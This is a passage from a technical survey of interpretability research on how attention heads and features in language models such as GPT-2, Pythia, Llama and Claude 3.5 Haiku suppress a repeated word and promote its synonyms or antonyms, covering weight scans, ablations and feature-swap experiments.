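The last two rows show the results of stricter tests of the attention mechanism. McDougall and colleagues first recomputed the attention on each token from the model's prediction of that token alone, which recovered 25 per cent of the effect and often missed cases involving proper nouns. They then also counted predictions of related forms and fitted a scale and an offset for each token in the vocabulary, which raised the figure to 61 per cent. Because they made both changes together, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the related forms.

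The first row is the most informative for synonyms. A push along a single direction, the source word's own unembedding vector, reproduces most of L10H7's effect on the predictions. As the previous section showed, such a push also lowers any synonym whose vector has a positive cosine with the source word's. However, KL divergence mostly reflects changes to probable words. If the head doubled a synonym's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, ignoring this would add only about 0.0004 to the divergence. So although the push leaves only 19 per cent of the head's effect unexplained, the head could still have a large effect on an unlikely synonym that the push doesn't reproduce.

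### What happens to related words

L10H7 often lowers another word more than the one it attends to. In 42 per cent of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the source token was among the ten most lowered tokens but wasn't first. In 90 per cent of those cases, the most lowered token was what they call "semantically related" to the source. If the 42 per cent and the earlier 78.24 per cent come from the same sample, as seems likely, the source token was lowered most in about 36 per cent of all cases, and a related token in at least 38 per cent.

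Two tokens count as "semantically related" here only if they differ in capitalisation, number or a leading space, if they share a root, or if the tokeniser produced one as a fragment of the other. For example, the head attended to "prisons" and lowered "prison", or attended to "Wrap" and lowered "wrapping". It also attended to "keley", the end of a split "Berkeley", and lowered the whole word. By this definition, "Small" and "smaller" are related to "small", but "little" and "tiny" aren't. McDougall and colleagues suggest the name *semantic copy suppression*, but they measured the suppression of surface variants and words with the same root.

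The overlap between unembedding vectors doesn't fully explain the pattern. The average cosine between the source token and the related token that fell furthest was 0.520. If the head wrote exactly the negative of the source token's unembedding vector, a related token with that cosine would fall further than the source only if its own vector were at least 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as long. That is unlikely in so many cases, so the head is probably writing something closer to what the variants have in common.

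This may be partly because each head in GPT-2 Small writes through a bottleneck of 64 dimensions, far too few to give each of the 50,257 tokens a separate direction. A head that must be able to lower almost any token therefore can't easily lower "prisons" without also lowering "prison".

No one has published the equivalent measurement for true synonyms. McDougall and colleagues did not score synonyms as a group, and their rules for related tokens exclude them. In at least 4 per cent of all cases, the most lowered token was neither the source nor a related form. The true share could be higher, because the published figures leave out the roughly 22 per cent of cases in which the source wasn't among the ten most lowered tokens. Some of these most lowered tokens may have been synonyms, but the figures don't show whether they were. When the head attends to "small", then, "little" could fall along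 with the surface variants, fall by less, or stay where it is relative to unrelated words. It could also rise, though that would be surprising for this head.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly found that when a prompt negated the word "Europe", the attention layers lowered "Europeans", "european" and "europe". In more than 30 per cent of the examples, a language model used as an annotator identified related tokens among those lowered most. But the tokens reported for "Europe" are again forms of the same word.

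Anyone with the weights of GPT-2 Small could fill much of this gap in an afternoon. In the OV matrix's column for "small", they could compare the entry for "little" with the entries for "big" and for unrelated words. They could also check the QK matrix's row for "little". In the synonym prompt, "little" is a likely prediction but isn't in the text, so the head can't attend to it. But if the row has a high entry for "small", correctly predicting "little" would increase the head's attention to "small". The head would then lower "small", and perhaps "little" as well.

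### Words the head leaves alone

The tokens that L10H7 lowers least when it attends to them are mostly function words, such as "of", "that", "their", "the" and "to". These matter little as source words, since few people would want synonyms for them. But the exceptions also include other kinds of words. One count classes 92.59 per cent of the vocabulary as suppressed, and a random sample of the remaining 3,724 tokens included "plainly", "utterly", "enhance", "obtaining" and "entire".

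All five have obvious synonyms. A test with "entire" as the source word and "whole" as the synonym might find no suppression and wrongly suggest that the head plays no part in the behaviour. The source words therefore need checking against the diagonal of the OV matrix before the experiment starts.

### What later tests of the same heads found

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found L10H7 by accident. A sparse autoencoder trained on the attention output of GPT-2 Small's layer 10 produced features that strongly lower the model's prediction of a token already in the context. Earlier occurrences of that token activate these features, and L10H7 contributes most to them.

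In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether L10H7 and L11H10 lower false statements in particular or repeated words in general. They used prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Unmodified, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 such prompts. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by 10 raised the number to 5,274. Doing the same to random heads in those layers mostly left the false answer in place.

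The researchers then put the true answer in the first sentence instead. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90 per cent when they multiplied the heads' attention by 5, and below 70 per cent when they multiplied it by 10. Accuracy should not have fallen if the heads lowered only falsehoods. The heads lowered true answers as well, which supports general copy suppression.

They also found that in 62 per cent of the prompts for GPT-2, the subject of the sentence already contained the true answer, so the model could copy it. With the heads at ten times their normal attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71 per cent of these prompts, but to only 23 per cent of the others. In 45 per cent of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Lowering a word therefore leads to whichever word the rest of the model ranks highest, which in this case was often another word from the prompt. Lowering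 "small" will produce "little" only if something else in the model already raises "little".

Without intervention, the heads in the experiment were usually too weak to stop the model from predicting the false answer. So even if L10H7 lowers "small", it may not lower it enough to change the prediction. The heads' effect also varied with the type of answer, such as a place or a language, so figures for names and places may not carry over to adjectives.

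L11H10, the other negative head, makes it harder to test L10H7 alone because it also performs copy suppression, one layer later. When L10H7 lowers "small", it weakens the prediction that draws L11H10's attention. Ablating L10H7 restores that prediction, so L11H10 suppresses "small" more strongly, which is a form of self-repair. An experiment should therefore ablate the two heads both separately and together.

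### Suppressing heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in several other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out most on their QK test were among the three that most suppressed the right name in Wang's sentences. They also found such heads in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so GPT-2's shared matrix can't be the only reason these heads exist. In Llama 2, the clearest examples were L26H28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and L30H24 in the 13-billion one, but their direct effects were much smaller. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the behaviour is spread across more heads in models that have more of them. In a large model, it may therefore be necessary to add up the effects of many heads.

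A head may attend to a word and lower it without performing copy suppression. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Medium, L19H1, that helps the model by lowering the wrong name in Wang's sentences. The heads that influence where L19H1 attends are mostly different from those that guide the name movers.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found heads with a similar effect in three Pythia models. In each fully trained model, they replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and picked the head whose replacement most reduced the right name's lead over the repeated name.

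| Model | Head | Attention to the repeated name | Projection onto that name's logit | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.934 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.336 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.527 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

Even without these heads, the models scored the right name higher in 78, 90 and 99 per cent of the prompts, so other components also contribute. The reduction in the lead includes both the heads' direct effect and any effect they have through later components. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that also attend to the repeated name, but help by shifting the name movers' attention away from it. The negative projections show that the Pythia heads lower the name directly, but the ablation doesn't separate this effect from any effect on later heads' attention.

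This way of choosing heads also misses heads like L10H7, which lowers the right answer in these sentences, because it selects only heads whose removal harms the right answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists Pythia 160M's L9H1 as a negative name mover and its L9H5 as a copy-suppression head. In the synonym task, where lowering "small" is useful, a search for helpful heads might find both kinds. They differ in what causes their attention. A head is performing copy suppression if it attends to "small" only when the model is about to predict "small", but not if it attends to the word because of something in the instructions.

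The most recent comparable result comes from a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested it on pairs of prompts with and without a negation that should change the answer. The experiment took the part of head L31H13's output that came from attending to the answer words and reset it to its value in the prompt without the negation. The log-probability of the original answer rose by 0.129 and that of the alternative fell by 0.028. Under negation, then, the head seems to lower the original answer and raise the alternative, which is the pattern the synonym claim requires.

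But these are log-probabilities, so the alternative's could have fallen simply because the original answer's rose. Suppose that the answers are single tokens and only the original's logit changes. To match the reported results, that logit would have to rise by 0.157, and the alternative's log-probability would fall by the reported 0.028 if the original's probability started at about 17 per cent. This estimate is rough, because the published values are averages over 1,540 pairs and cover whole answers, but it shows that the result is evidence of suppression and not, on its own, of promotion.

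### Neurons that lower words

MLP neurons can lower words as well. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined neurons that respond to particular tokens and found that over 80 per cent of them write a vector that points away from those tokens. These neurons also promote likely next words, so one that detects "small" would lower "small" and perhaps raise "business". This is useful because a word rarely follows itself immediately. In the synonym prompt, however, the prediction comes several tokens after "small", following a quotation mark, and a neuron that responds only to "small" as the current token would not fire there.

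Other neurons, called *suppression neurons*, lower the probability of certain words. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found them in the last layers of GPT-2 models, where they may sharpen the final prediction or improve its calibration. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that they were densest in the final layers of every model it studied and outnumbered the neurons that promote tokens there. It proposes that they delete features that are no longer useful, lower the probability of invalid tokens or adjust the model's confidence.

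None of these studies shows that the late neurons respond to repetition. An MLP receives input only from its own position, so it can't lower "small" for having appeared earlier unless attention supplies that information. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about MLPs that lower answers a model has already given. A neuron could also lower "small" merely because the word is the leading candidate. To help tell these cases apart, one could compare two prompts in which "small" is an equally strong leading candidate, but only one of which already contains the word. A neuron that lowers "small" equally in both is adjusting the model's confidence, while one that lowers it only when the prompt already contains it is responding to the repetition.

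## Finding heads that favour related words over the word itself

L10H7 suppresses a word but does not promote its synonyms. If another head does both, its OV circuit should show this, so one can search for such a head without running the model on any prompt.

### Scanning the weights

The scan needs a list of source words, their synonyms and antonyms, and some unrelated words, all single tokens. For each head, it computes the same OV table that McDougall and colleagues computed for L10H7, but keeps only the entries for the listed words. The resulting small table $M$ swaps their rows and columns, so each row is a word the head might attend to and each column is a word whose logit might change.

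The pattern to look for is a negative diagonal with positive entries at the synonyms, both measured against unrelated words. *Forbidden Facts* has a score for the diagonal. It averages $M_{ii} - M_{ij}$ over pairs of different tokens, and a low value means that the head lowers the token it attends to more than it lowers other tokens. This doesn't reveal which other tokens rise, so the scan needs three averages:

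$$\overline{M_{s,s} - M_{s,c}} < 0, \qquad \overline{M_{s,t} - M_{s,c}} > 0, \qquad \overline{M_{s,t} - M_{s,a}} > 0.$$

Here $s$ is the source word, $t$ a synonym, $a$ an antonym and $c$ an unrelated word. The first two inequalities define the claim, but are applied here to weights instead of prompts. The third rules out heads that promote every word on the same topic.

A scan of many heads will also find some that pass by chance. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120, so a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would pass about 7 heads in the first model and 256 in the second even if none had the pattern. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which screens 630 million possible connections between parts of GPT-2 Small, treats this as a multiple-testing problem. To control for chance, one can shuffle the synonym lists among the source words many times, recompute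 the averages each time, and keep only heads whose real scores remain significant after correcting for the number of heads.

### What different heads would look like

A toy model helps in reading the table. Suppose every word has a topic coordinate, a polarity coordinate and a coordinate that no other word shares. "Small", "little" and "big" all have 1 for the topic of size, while polarity is −1 for "small" and "little" and +1 for "big". Each word has 1 on its own coordinate. A head multiplies the coordinates of the word it attends to by three factors, one for each coordinate. Its effect on another word's logit is the dot product of the result with that other word's coordinates.

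| Type of head | Factors for topic, polarity and own coordinate | Effect on "small" | Effect on "little" | Effect on "big" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the word | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Raises the whole category | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raises the antonym | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowers the word and raises its synonyms | 1, 1, −3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The head attends to "small" in every row, and an unrelated word would always score 0. Real heads don't use coordinates this simple, but the difference between the last two rows should also hold for them. A head that promotes antonyms has to reverse the polarity, while one that promotes synonyms has to keep the polarity and reverse whatever is specific to the word.

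### Antonym heads

A researcher has run this kind of scan for antonyms on 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters. The scan used a list of 108 words, made up of 54 pairs of opposites such as "hot" and "cold". The first half of the list held one word from each pair and the second half held their opposites in the same order, so an antonym head shows two diagonal stripes in the resulting table, one on each side of the main diagonal. Each head's score was the share of rows in which the antonym had the highest entry. Random guessing would score below 1 per cent.

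Visual inspection showed antonym heads in 11 of the 13 models. The two without clear antonym heads were the smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. The best head in Pythia-1b picked the antonym in a little over 60 per cent of rows. Some of its errors came from the word list. For example, it mapped "loud" to "soft", which counted as wrong because the listed opposite of "soft" was "hard". Scores generally rose with model size, but in both the GPT-2 and Pythia families, the largest model tested scored lower than the next largest.

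The word itself is one of the 108 candidates, so in every correct row the head favours the antonym over the word it attends to. The word's own entry could still be positive but smaller, so this doesn't show that the head lowers the word. Head 3 in layer 15 of Pythia-2.8b, however, has a visible line of negative entries along the main diagonal, which holds each word's own entry, as well as positive entries at the antonyms. It is the closest published case of a single head that lowers a word and raises related words.

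The evidence for this head is a coloured plot of its weights, though, and the relatives it raises are opposites. The list wasn't built to include synonyms, so the plot doesn't settle what happens to them. In the toy model, at least three sets of factors would produce the same visible pattern:

| Factors for topic, polarity and own coordinate | "small" | "little" | "big" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −2, 0 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
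| 1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, −1, −3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

The head suppresses the synonym in the first case, leaves it unchanged in the second and promotes it in the third. Adding a few synonyms to the word list would distinguish the three cases. But "big" gains more than "little" in all of them, so the model would need other components besides such a head to answer a question about synonyms.

The same scan also found *category induction heads*, which raise all the words in a category about equally. Their tables have three stripes instead of two, because the main diagonal is positive too. A scan that compared synonyms only with unrelated words would misclassify these heads as synonym heads. Either the positive diagonal or a comparison of synonyms with antonyms can tell them apart. Such a head could still promote the synonyms if a second component lowered the source word and a third ruled out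 the antonyms.

In nearly all the top-scoring antonym heads, the largest eigenvalues of the OV matrix have a negative real part and almost no imaginary part, so the head reverses some directions without rotating them. The category induction head in Pythia-1b lacks this pattern. The reversed directions might carry polarity, but the researcher's attempt to isolate and manipulate them was inconclusive. Elhage and colleagues' copying measure is also negative for heads that lower the logit of the token they attend to. A negative eigenvalue therefore can't show whether a head reverses the polarity of "small" or the part specific to that word.

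To test whether the heads matter when a model runs, the researcher gave four models a text with a pair of opposites on each line, mean-ablated each head in turn, and measured the average loss on the second word of each pair. In two of the four models, ablating the head with the best antonym score raised this loss the most. This is decent evidence that those two heads help to produce antonyms, but it doesn't show how, since the loss would rise whether the head had been making "cold" more likely or "hot" less likely.

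### A head that looks for relatives and skips the word

Head L1H5 in GPT-2 Small attends from a word to related words earlier in the text. At "red", it attends to earlier colours such as "blue" and "green" but not to an earlier "red". The tokens with the highest attention scores for "red" include several forms of "green" and "blue" but no form of "red". If the text contains no other word from the same category, the head attends to the marker at the beginning of the text.

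Mean-ablating each component before L1H5 showed that the head's behaviour depends only on the token embeddings and the first MLP. Removing positional information or the first attention layer changed almost nothing. L1H5's preferences can therefore be computed from the weights for any pair of words.

Let $x$ be the vector of the current word and $y$ that of an earlier one. The attention score is $x W_{QK}\, y^\top$, which is a *bilinear form* (a function of two vectors that is linear in each). Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $T$, where $T^\top = -T$. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to a word's score with itself, because $x T x^\top$ is a single number and so equals its own transpose, which is $-x T x^\top$. Only zero equals its own negative. If $S$ has eigenvectors $p_i$ of length 1 with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, then

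$$x S y^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(x \cdot p_i)(y \cdot p_i), \qquad x S x^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(x \cdot p_i)^2.$$

Squares are never negative, so only a negative eigenvalue can reduce a word's score with itself. That eigenvalue's term can be zero for two different words, because one of them may have no component along its eigenvector.

For example, suppose that "red" has a coordinate of 2 along a direction that all colours share, with eigenvalue +1, and a coordinate of 1 along a direction of its own, with eigenvalue −3. "Blue" shares the first coordinate but not the second, and "cat" has neither. Ignoring the antisymmetric part, the scores are

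- "red" with "blue": $1 \times 2 \times 2 = 4$
- "red" with "red": $1 \times 2^2 - 3 \times 1^2 = 1$
- "red" with "cat": $0$

If these were the only three words available, the softmax would give "blue" 94 per cent of the attention and the earlier "red" 5 per cent. As in the last row of the first table above, the factor on what words share is positive and the factor on what is unique to each is negative.

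The researchers found that the symmetric part reproduces the head's behaviour on its own. They then multiplied all its negative eigenvalues by 1.1, 0 or −0.5 and recomputed the table of attention scores. In the example, these factors would change the score of "red" with itself from 1 to 0.7, 4 or 5.5 respectively, while its score with "blue" would stay at 4. In the real head, words' scores with themselves also rose as the factor fell, and the scores still grouped words into categories.

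Part of this result was inevitable, because each negative term in a word's score with itself is a negative eigenvalue times a square, and shrinking that eigenvalue toward zero raises the score in any head. It is more informative that the categories survived, since this suggests that the positive eigenvalues are enough to preserve them. But the experiment recalculated attention scores and didn't measure the model's predictions.

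L1H5's behaviour is also only analogous to synonym promotion, because skipping a word in attention is not the same as lowering its logit. Its effect on the logits depends on its OV circuit and on how ten later layers process its output. In `A synonym of "small" is "`, the model predicts the answer at the last quotation mark, where the head's query is for words related to the quotation mark, not to "small". At "small", the query would be for earlier words about size, but the prompt contains none. The head's published examples are also words from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", rather than synonyms. Whether it treats "little" as a word related to "small" or as another form of the same word remains untested.

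### How many negative eigenvalues a head should have

The researchers reported that 33 of the 64 eigenvalues they examined in L1H5 were negative and suggested that this explains the head's behaviour. But random signs would produce 32 negative eigenvalues on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so the count is not evidence that the head is unusual.

O'Desky (2026) later reported a much stronger result in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*. In all 9,512 heads of fourteen models, including GPT-2 Small, exactly half of the non-zero eigenvalues of the symmetric part were negative. GPT-2 Small's heads have 64 dimensions, so each has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. The earlier count covered only the 64 largest in absolute value.

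O'Desky proves that this balance follows from the way attention heads are built. A simple identity shows why. A word's score with itself is the dot product of its query and its key, and each of the 64 products in that sum can be rewritten as

$$q_i k_i = \tfrac{1}{4}(q_i + k_i)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(q_i - k_i)^2.$$

Each dimension of the head thus contributes one positive and one negative square. As long as the 128 query and key coordinates are linearly independent, as they are for almost any choice of weights, there are exactly 64 squares of each sign. L3H0 attends to earlier copies of the current word and L1H5 avoids them, yet both heads have the same number of negative eigenvalues.

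The heads could differ in the size of their eigenvalues and in how strongly each word's vector aligns with the corresponding directions. In randomly initialised heads, the positive and negative eigenvalues nearly mirror each other, but training changes their sizes. In O'Desky's classification of the heads in trained GPT-2 Small, the positive eigenvalues are larger in 37 per cent of heads, the negative ones are larger in 29 per cent (42 heads), and the rest fall in between. Yet L1H5 was the only outlier when the original researchers tested every head for attention to category mates, so larger negative eigenvalues alone don't produce the behaviour.

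A better baseline would use the average score of a word with itself minus its average score with other words in its category, rather than eigenvalues. One could then compare L1H5 on this measure with the other 143 heads and with random matrices of the same shape.

### Scoring every head for named relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the scan to 20 relations, including synonyms, antonyms and plain copying. Take a relation $R$ and a set $D_R$ of word pairs, such as "ill" and "sick". A head's score is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the $k$ highest entries in the row of the first:

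$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\,\big].$$

Here $M_s$ is the row for the source word, with one entry per vocabulary token. Negating the row gives the suppressing counterpart, which counts how often the second word is among the $k$ lowest entries. For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models because of their larger vocabulary. For copying it is 1, or 3 in the Llama models.

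Elhelo and Geva say that a head implements a relation if its score reaches 15 per cent. They checked this threshold on random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones. In five of the six models no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 out of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the trained heads. The trained heads break down as follows for the relations that matter here:

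| Model | Heads that raise synonyms | Heads that raise antonyms | Heads that lower the word itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| Phi-2 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Pythia 12B | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 11 | 2 |

A head that lowers a word and raises its synonyms would count in both the second and fourth columns. The published totals don't show whether any head appears in both, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where none does because no head met the threshold for suppressing copies. The closest head suppressed copies for only 11 per cent of words.

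The synonym heads may not favour synonyms over the source word. The score depends on whether the synonym is among the ten highest entries, but not on whether the source word ranks above it. A copying head that raises "small" by 3 and "little" by 2 could therefore count as a synonym head. The comparison with random matrices doesn't rule this out, because random matrices don't copy. A category induction head could likewise count as both a synonym head and an antonym head.

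Synonym heads are weak. In the five models for which Elhelo and Geva give maximum scores, the best synonym head covered between 17 and 36 per cent of pairs, while the best antonym head covered between 37 and 64 per cent. Synonymy was also the hardest relation to identify with Diera and Scherp's probes. This may be because synonym pairs have less in common that a single matrix can use. An antonym head can reverse the same few directions for many words, but the difference between "ill" and "sick" has little to do with the difference between "small" and "little".

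Elhelo and Geva compared the scores with the heads' outputs on real prompts. For synonyms in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.79 when each head could attend only to the source word and 0.69 when it could attend to the whole prompt. They also removed the heads for some relations, though not synonyms or antonyms, and measured the effect on the model's answers. Removing the 75 heads with the highest scores for capital cities reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97 per cent to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95 per cent.

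A head's weights also don't show when it acts. L8H11 in GPT-2 Small has a name-copying score of 0.88 based on its weights. Its output scored only 0.23 on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 on a list of repeated names. A synonym head could similarly be inactive in most text but active when the user requests synonyms.

### Later evidence on heads that raise and lower words

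A model can favour synonyms even if nothing suppresses the word itself. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish the token induction heads described earlier from *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They gave models a list of ten words followed by a matching list of synonyms, antonyms, translations or copies, and mean-ablated the top heads of each kind. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the concept heads damaged performance on synonyms, antonyms and translation. Ablating the token heads destroyed copying of random tokens but left the tasks that depend on meaning intact.

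With 32 token induction heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy, for example changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". The ablation removed support for the exact words but did not suppress them. A model can therefore output a synonym because verbatim copying is weak, which is easy to mistake for active suppression from the output alone.

Ablating the token induction heads left the model able to copy ordinary English words, so concept induction heads must support the source word too. They therefore can't explain on their own why a model would favour synonyms over the word itself. They could still promote the synonyms, as a head that raises the whole category would, but with a meaning precise enough for translation.

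*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that solves number puzzles on a grid, and describes heads that each monitor one region, such as a column. Their direct effect lowers digits already present in the region and raises the absent ones. The desired pattern for words is similar, where a head would lower the words already used and raise the rest of their category. Synonyms are a much harder problem, because there are only a few digits and all the absent ones are equally acceptable.

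*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* counted how often each head promoted or suppressed particular words while language models listed several answers to a factual question. Heads that promoted words more often also suppressed words more often, and most heads did a moderate amount of both. Because these are rates over many prompts, they don't show that a head lowers a word and raises a related one at the same time. The answers to one question, such as cities in the same country, also aren't synonyms.

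A head's role can also change with the task. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found a group of six heads in Pythia-410M that suppressed the correct answer when the model had to infer a rule about numbers from examples. On prompts that asked for antonyms, removing the same heads reduced the correct antonym's logit by 1.56, so they had been promoting it. On prompts about capital cities, they again suppressed the correct answer. A scan that identifies a head as a suppressor on one kind of prompt therefore doesn't show what the head will do when the model has to produce a synonym.

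The most promising refinement is to replace the toy coordinates with measured ones. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) used the weights of concept and token induction heads in Llama-2-7b to separate what a word means from how it is written. After a transformation built from the concept heads, analogies such as Athens − Greece + China gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for the raw hidden states. The token heads gave a second transformation, in which coding − code + dance gave "dancing". One could pass each head's output through both transformations and look for a head that adds the meaning of "small" and subtracts its written form.

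## Finding what tells the model to give a synonym

An antonym head's weights store its mapping, but the prompt has to determine when the model uses it. In `A synonym of "small" is "`, the word "synonym" specifies the relation to apply to "small". If a model represents the relation separately from the word it applies to, researchers should be able to replace its representation of the relation without changing its representation of the word.

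### Swapping the relation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three prompts asking for the opposite of "small", one each in English, French and Chinese, and drew an attribution graph for each. Much of the mechanism was the same in all three. Of 27 features they classed as language-independent, 20 were active on every prompt, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three simplified graphs.

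They divide the computation into an operation (finding the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language. To test this division, they replaced the features for one part at a time:

| Part | Where its features are active | Replacement | What the model then predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | Features for "synonym" | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
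| Operand | Early layers, the token for "small" | Features for the heat of "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, last token | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The antonym features in the first row become active just before the model predicts an opposite. Lindsey and colleagues looked for equivalent synonym features by running `A synonym of "small" is "`, and found a similar cluster at the same depth. In the three original prompts, they then pushed the antonym features below zero and switched on the synonym features. Haiku gave a suitable synonym in English, French and Chinese, even though the synonym features all came from an English prompt. Features in later layers that promote words for "large" became less active.

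The swap worked only when the synonym features were much stronger than normal. Lindsey and colleagues set them to 6 times their activation in the synonym prompt, and the synonym became more likely than the antonym at about 4 times. The swap produced the right kind of word in three languages, with a similar crossover point in each, which would be unlikely if the large increase had damaged the model. It's more likely that the swap needed this much strength because the features capture only part of the model's signal, or because the word "opposite" still affects the answer by other routes.

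The synonym features are not the antonym features with the sign reversed. Each feature has one vector that determines what activates it and another that determines what it writes. For every pair of one synonym feature and one antonym feature, the activating vectors had a positive dot product, so similar inputs tend to activate both. The lowest dot product between the vectors they write was slightly negative. Adding the synonym features is therefore different from removing the antonym features, and the experiment did both.

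The result is good evidence that a separate signal can lead a model to a synonym. It is weaker evidence about suppression, because the published results don't include the logit of "small" before and after the swap. The swap also used only one adjective. Contributors from several organisations caution, in a review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, that an attribution graph describes one run on one prompt and not a general algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

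### How the "opposite" signal acts

The graphs showed features for "small" leading to features for "large", but they treated attention as fixed, so they didn't explain why heads attended where they did. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the antonym features worked by changing where certain heads attend. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues tested this on the French prompt `Le contraire de "petit" est "`.

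Their method, *QK attribution*, uses the fact that an attention score is a product of two vectors and the QK matrix. If sparse autoencoders rewrite both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q W_{QK}\, x_k^\top = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i\, \beta_j\; f_i W_{QK}\, g_j^\top.$$

Here $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that attends, with features $f_i$ and activations $\alpha_i$, and $x_k$ is the residual stream at the position that receives attention, with features $g_j$ and activations $\beta_j$. The full sum also has terms for a constant and for the parts of the residual streams that the autoencoders don't reconstruct. Each remaining term is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

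Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to the step from "small" to "large". A head's contribution depends on both its attention and how its OV circuit transforms the features it reads. A limited group of heads accounted for the step. Features for "opposite" at the last position and features for adjectives at "petit" both helped direct these heads' attention.

A small change in an attention score can greatly change how much attention a position receives. Suppose "petit" has a score of 4, ten other positions have scores of 0, and the "opposite" features contribute 3 of the 4. "Petit" then receives 85 per cent of the head's attention. Without the "opposite" features, it receives 21 per cent, and the head writes about a quarter as much "large" information from "petit" into the prediction.

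So the "opposite" signal doesn't need to encode the answer, "grand". It can direct attention to "petit" in heads that turn smallness into largeness, like the antonym heads that a weight scan found in open models. This resembles the earlier design in which the instruction changes how later components behave, but for antonyms. No one has published the same analysis for synonym features. They could direct attention to "small" in a head that turns it into "little" or in a copy-suppression head, or they could change what the MLPs retrieve.

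### What remains when the signal is gone

As the first section described, inhibiting the "opposite" features made Haiku predict "petit" itself along with "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the adjective features at "petit" had a similar but weaker effect. "Peu" and "faible" are only loose synonyms of "petit", because "peu" means "little" in the sense of "not much" and "faible" means "weak" or "low". Haiku seems to have fallen back on words broadly related in meaning to "petit".

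The results list the model's top predictions without their logits, so they don't show whether anything promoted the three words when the "opposite" features were inhibited. The words may already have been strong candidates, with only "grand" above them. In either case, a model that has to answer with a synonym also needs a mechanism to exclude the word itself, and neither Anthropic study identifies one.

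Copying from the prompt could explain why "petit" came back, but there may be other causes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a comparable case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the activation of a single neuron associated with capitals switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. The model can't have copied "Texas" from the question about Dallas, because the word isn't there. Apparently, an operand that the model has already computed can become the answer when the operation fails.

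Both Haiku experiments weakened the signal for "opposite", but the model returned to "petit" in one and gave a synonym in the other, where the researchers had also added synonym features. This suggests that the synonym features help to rank the synonym above the source word. However, the experiments also used different kinds of features and intervened at different points, which could have contributed to the different results.

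A control experiment could settle the matter by pushing the antonym features below zero by the same amount, with and without the synonym features, and comparing the logits of "small", "little" and unrelated words. Anthropic has released tools for changing features in this way and has used them to study multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

### Function vectors

Lindsey and colleagues describe their synonym and antonym features as *function vectors*, an idea from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). A function vector is a single vector that makes a model carry out a task when researchers add it to the residual stream.

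Todd and colleagues extracted these vectors from prompts that show a task by example, such as ten pairs of opposites followed by a new word. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many such prompts. Next, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer infer the task. In this second set of prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the first set and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ of the heads with the largest effects across many tasks:

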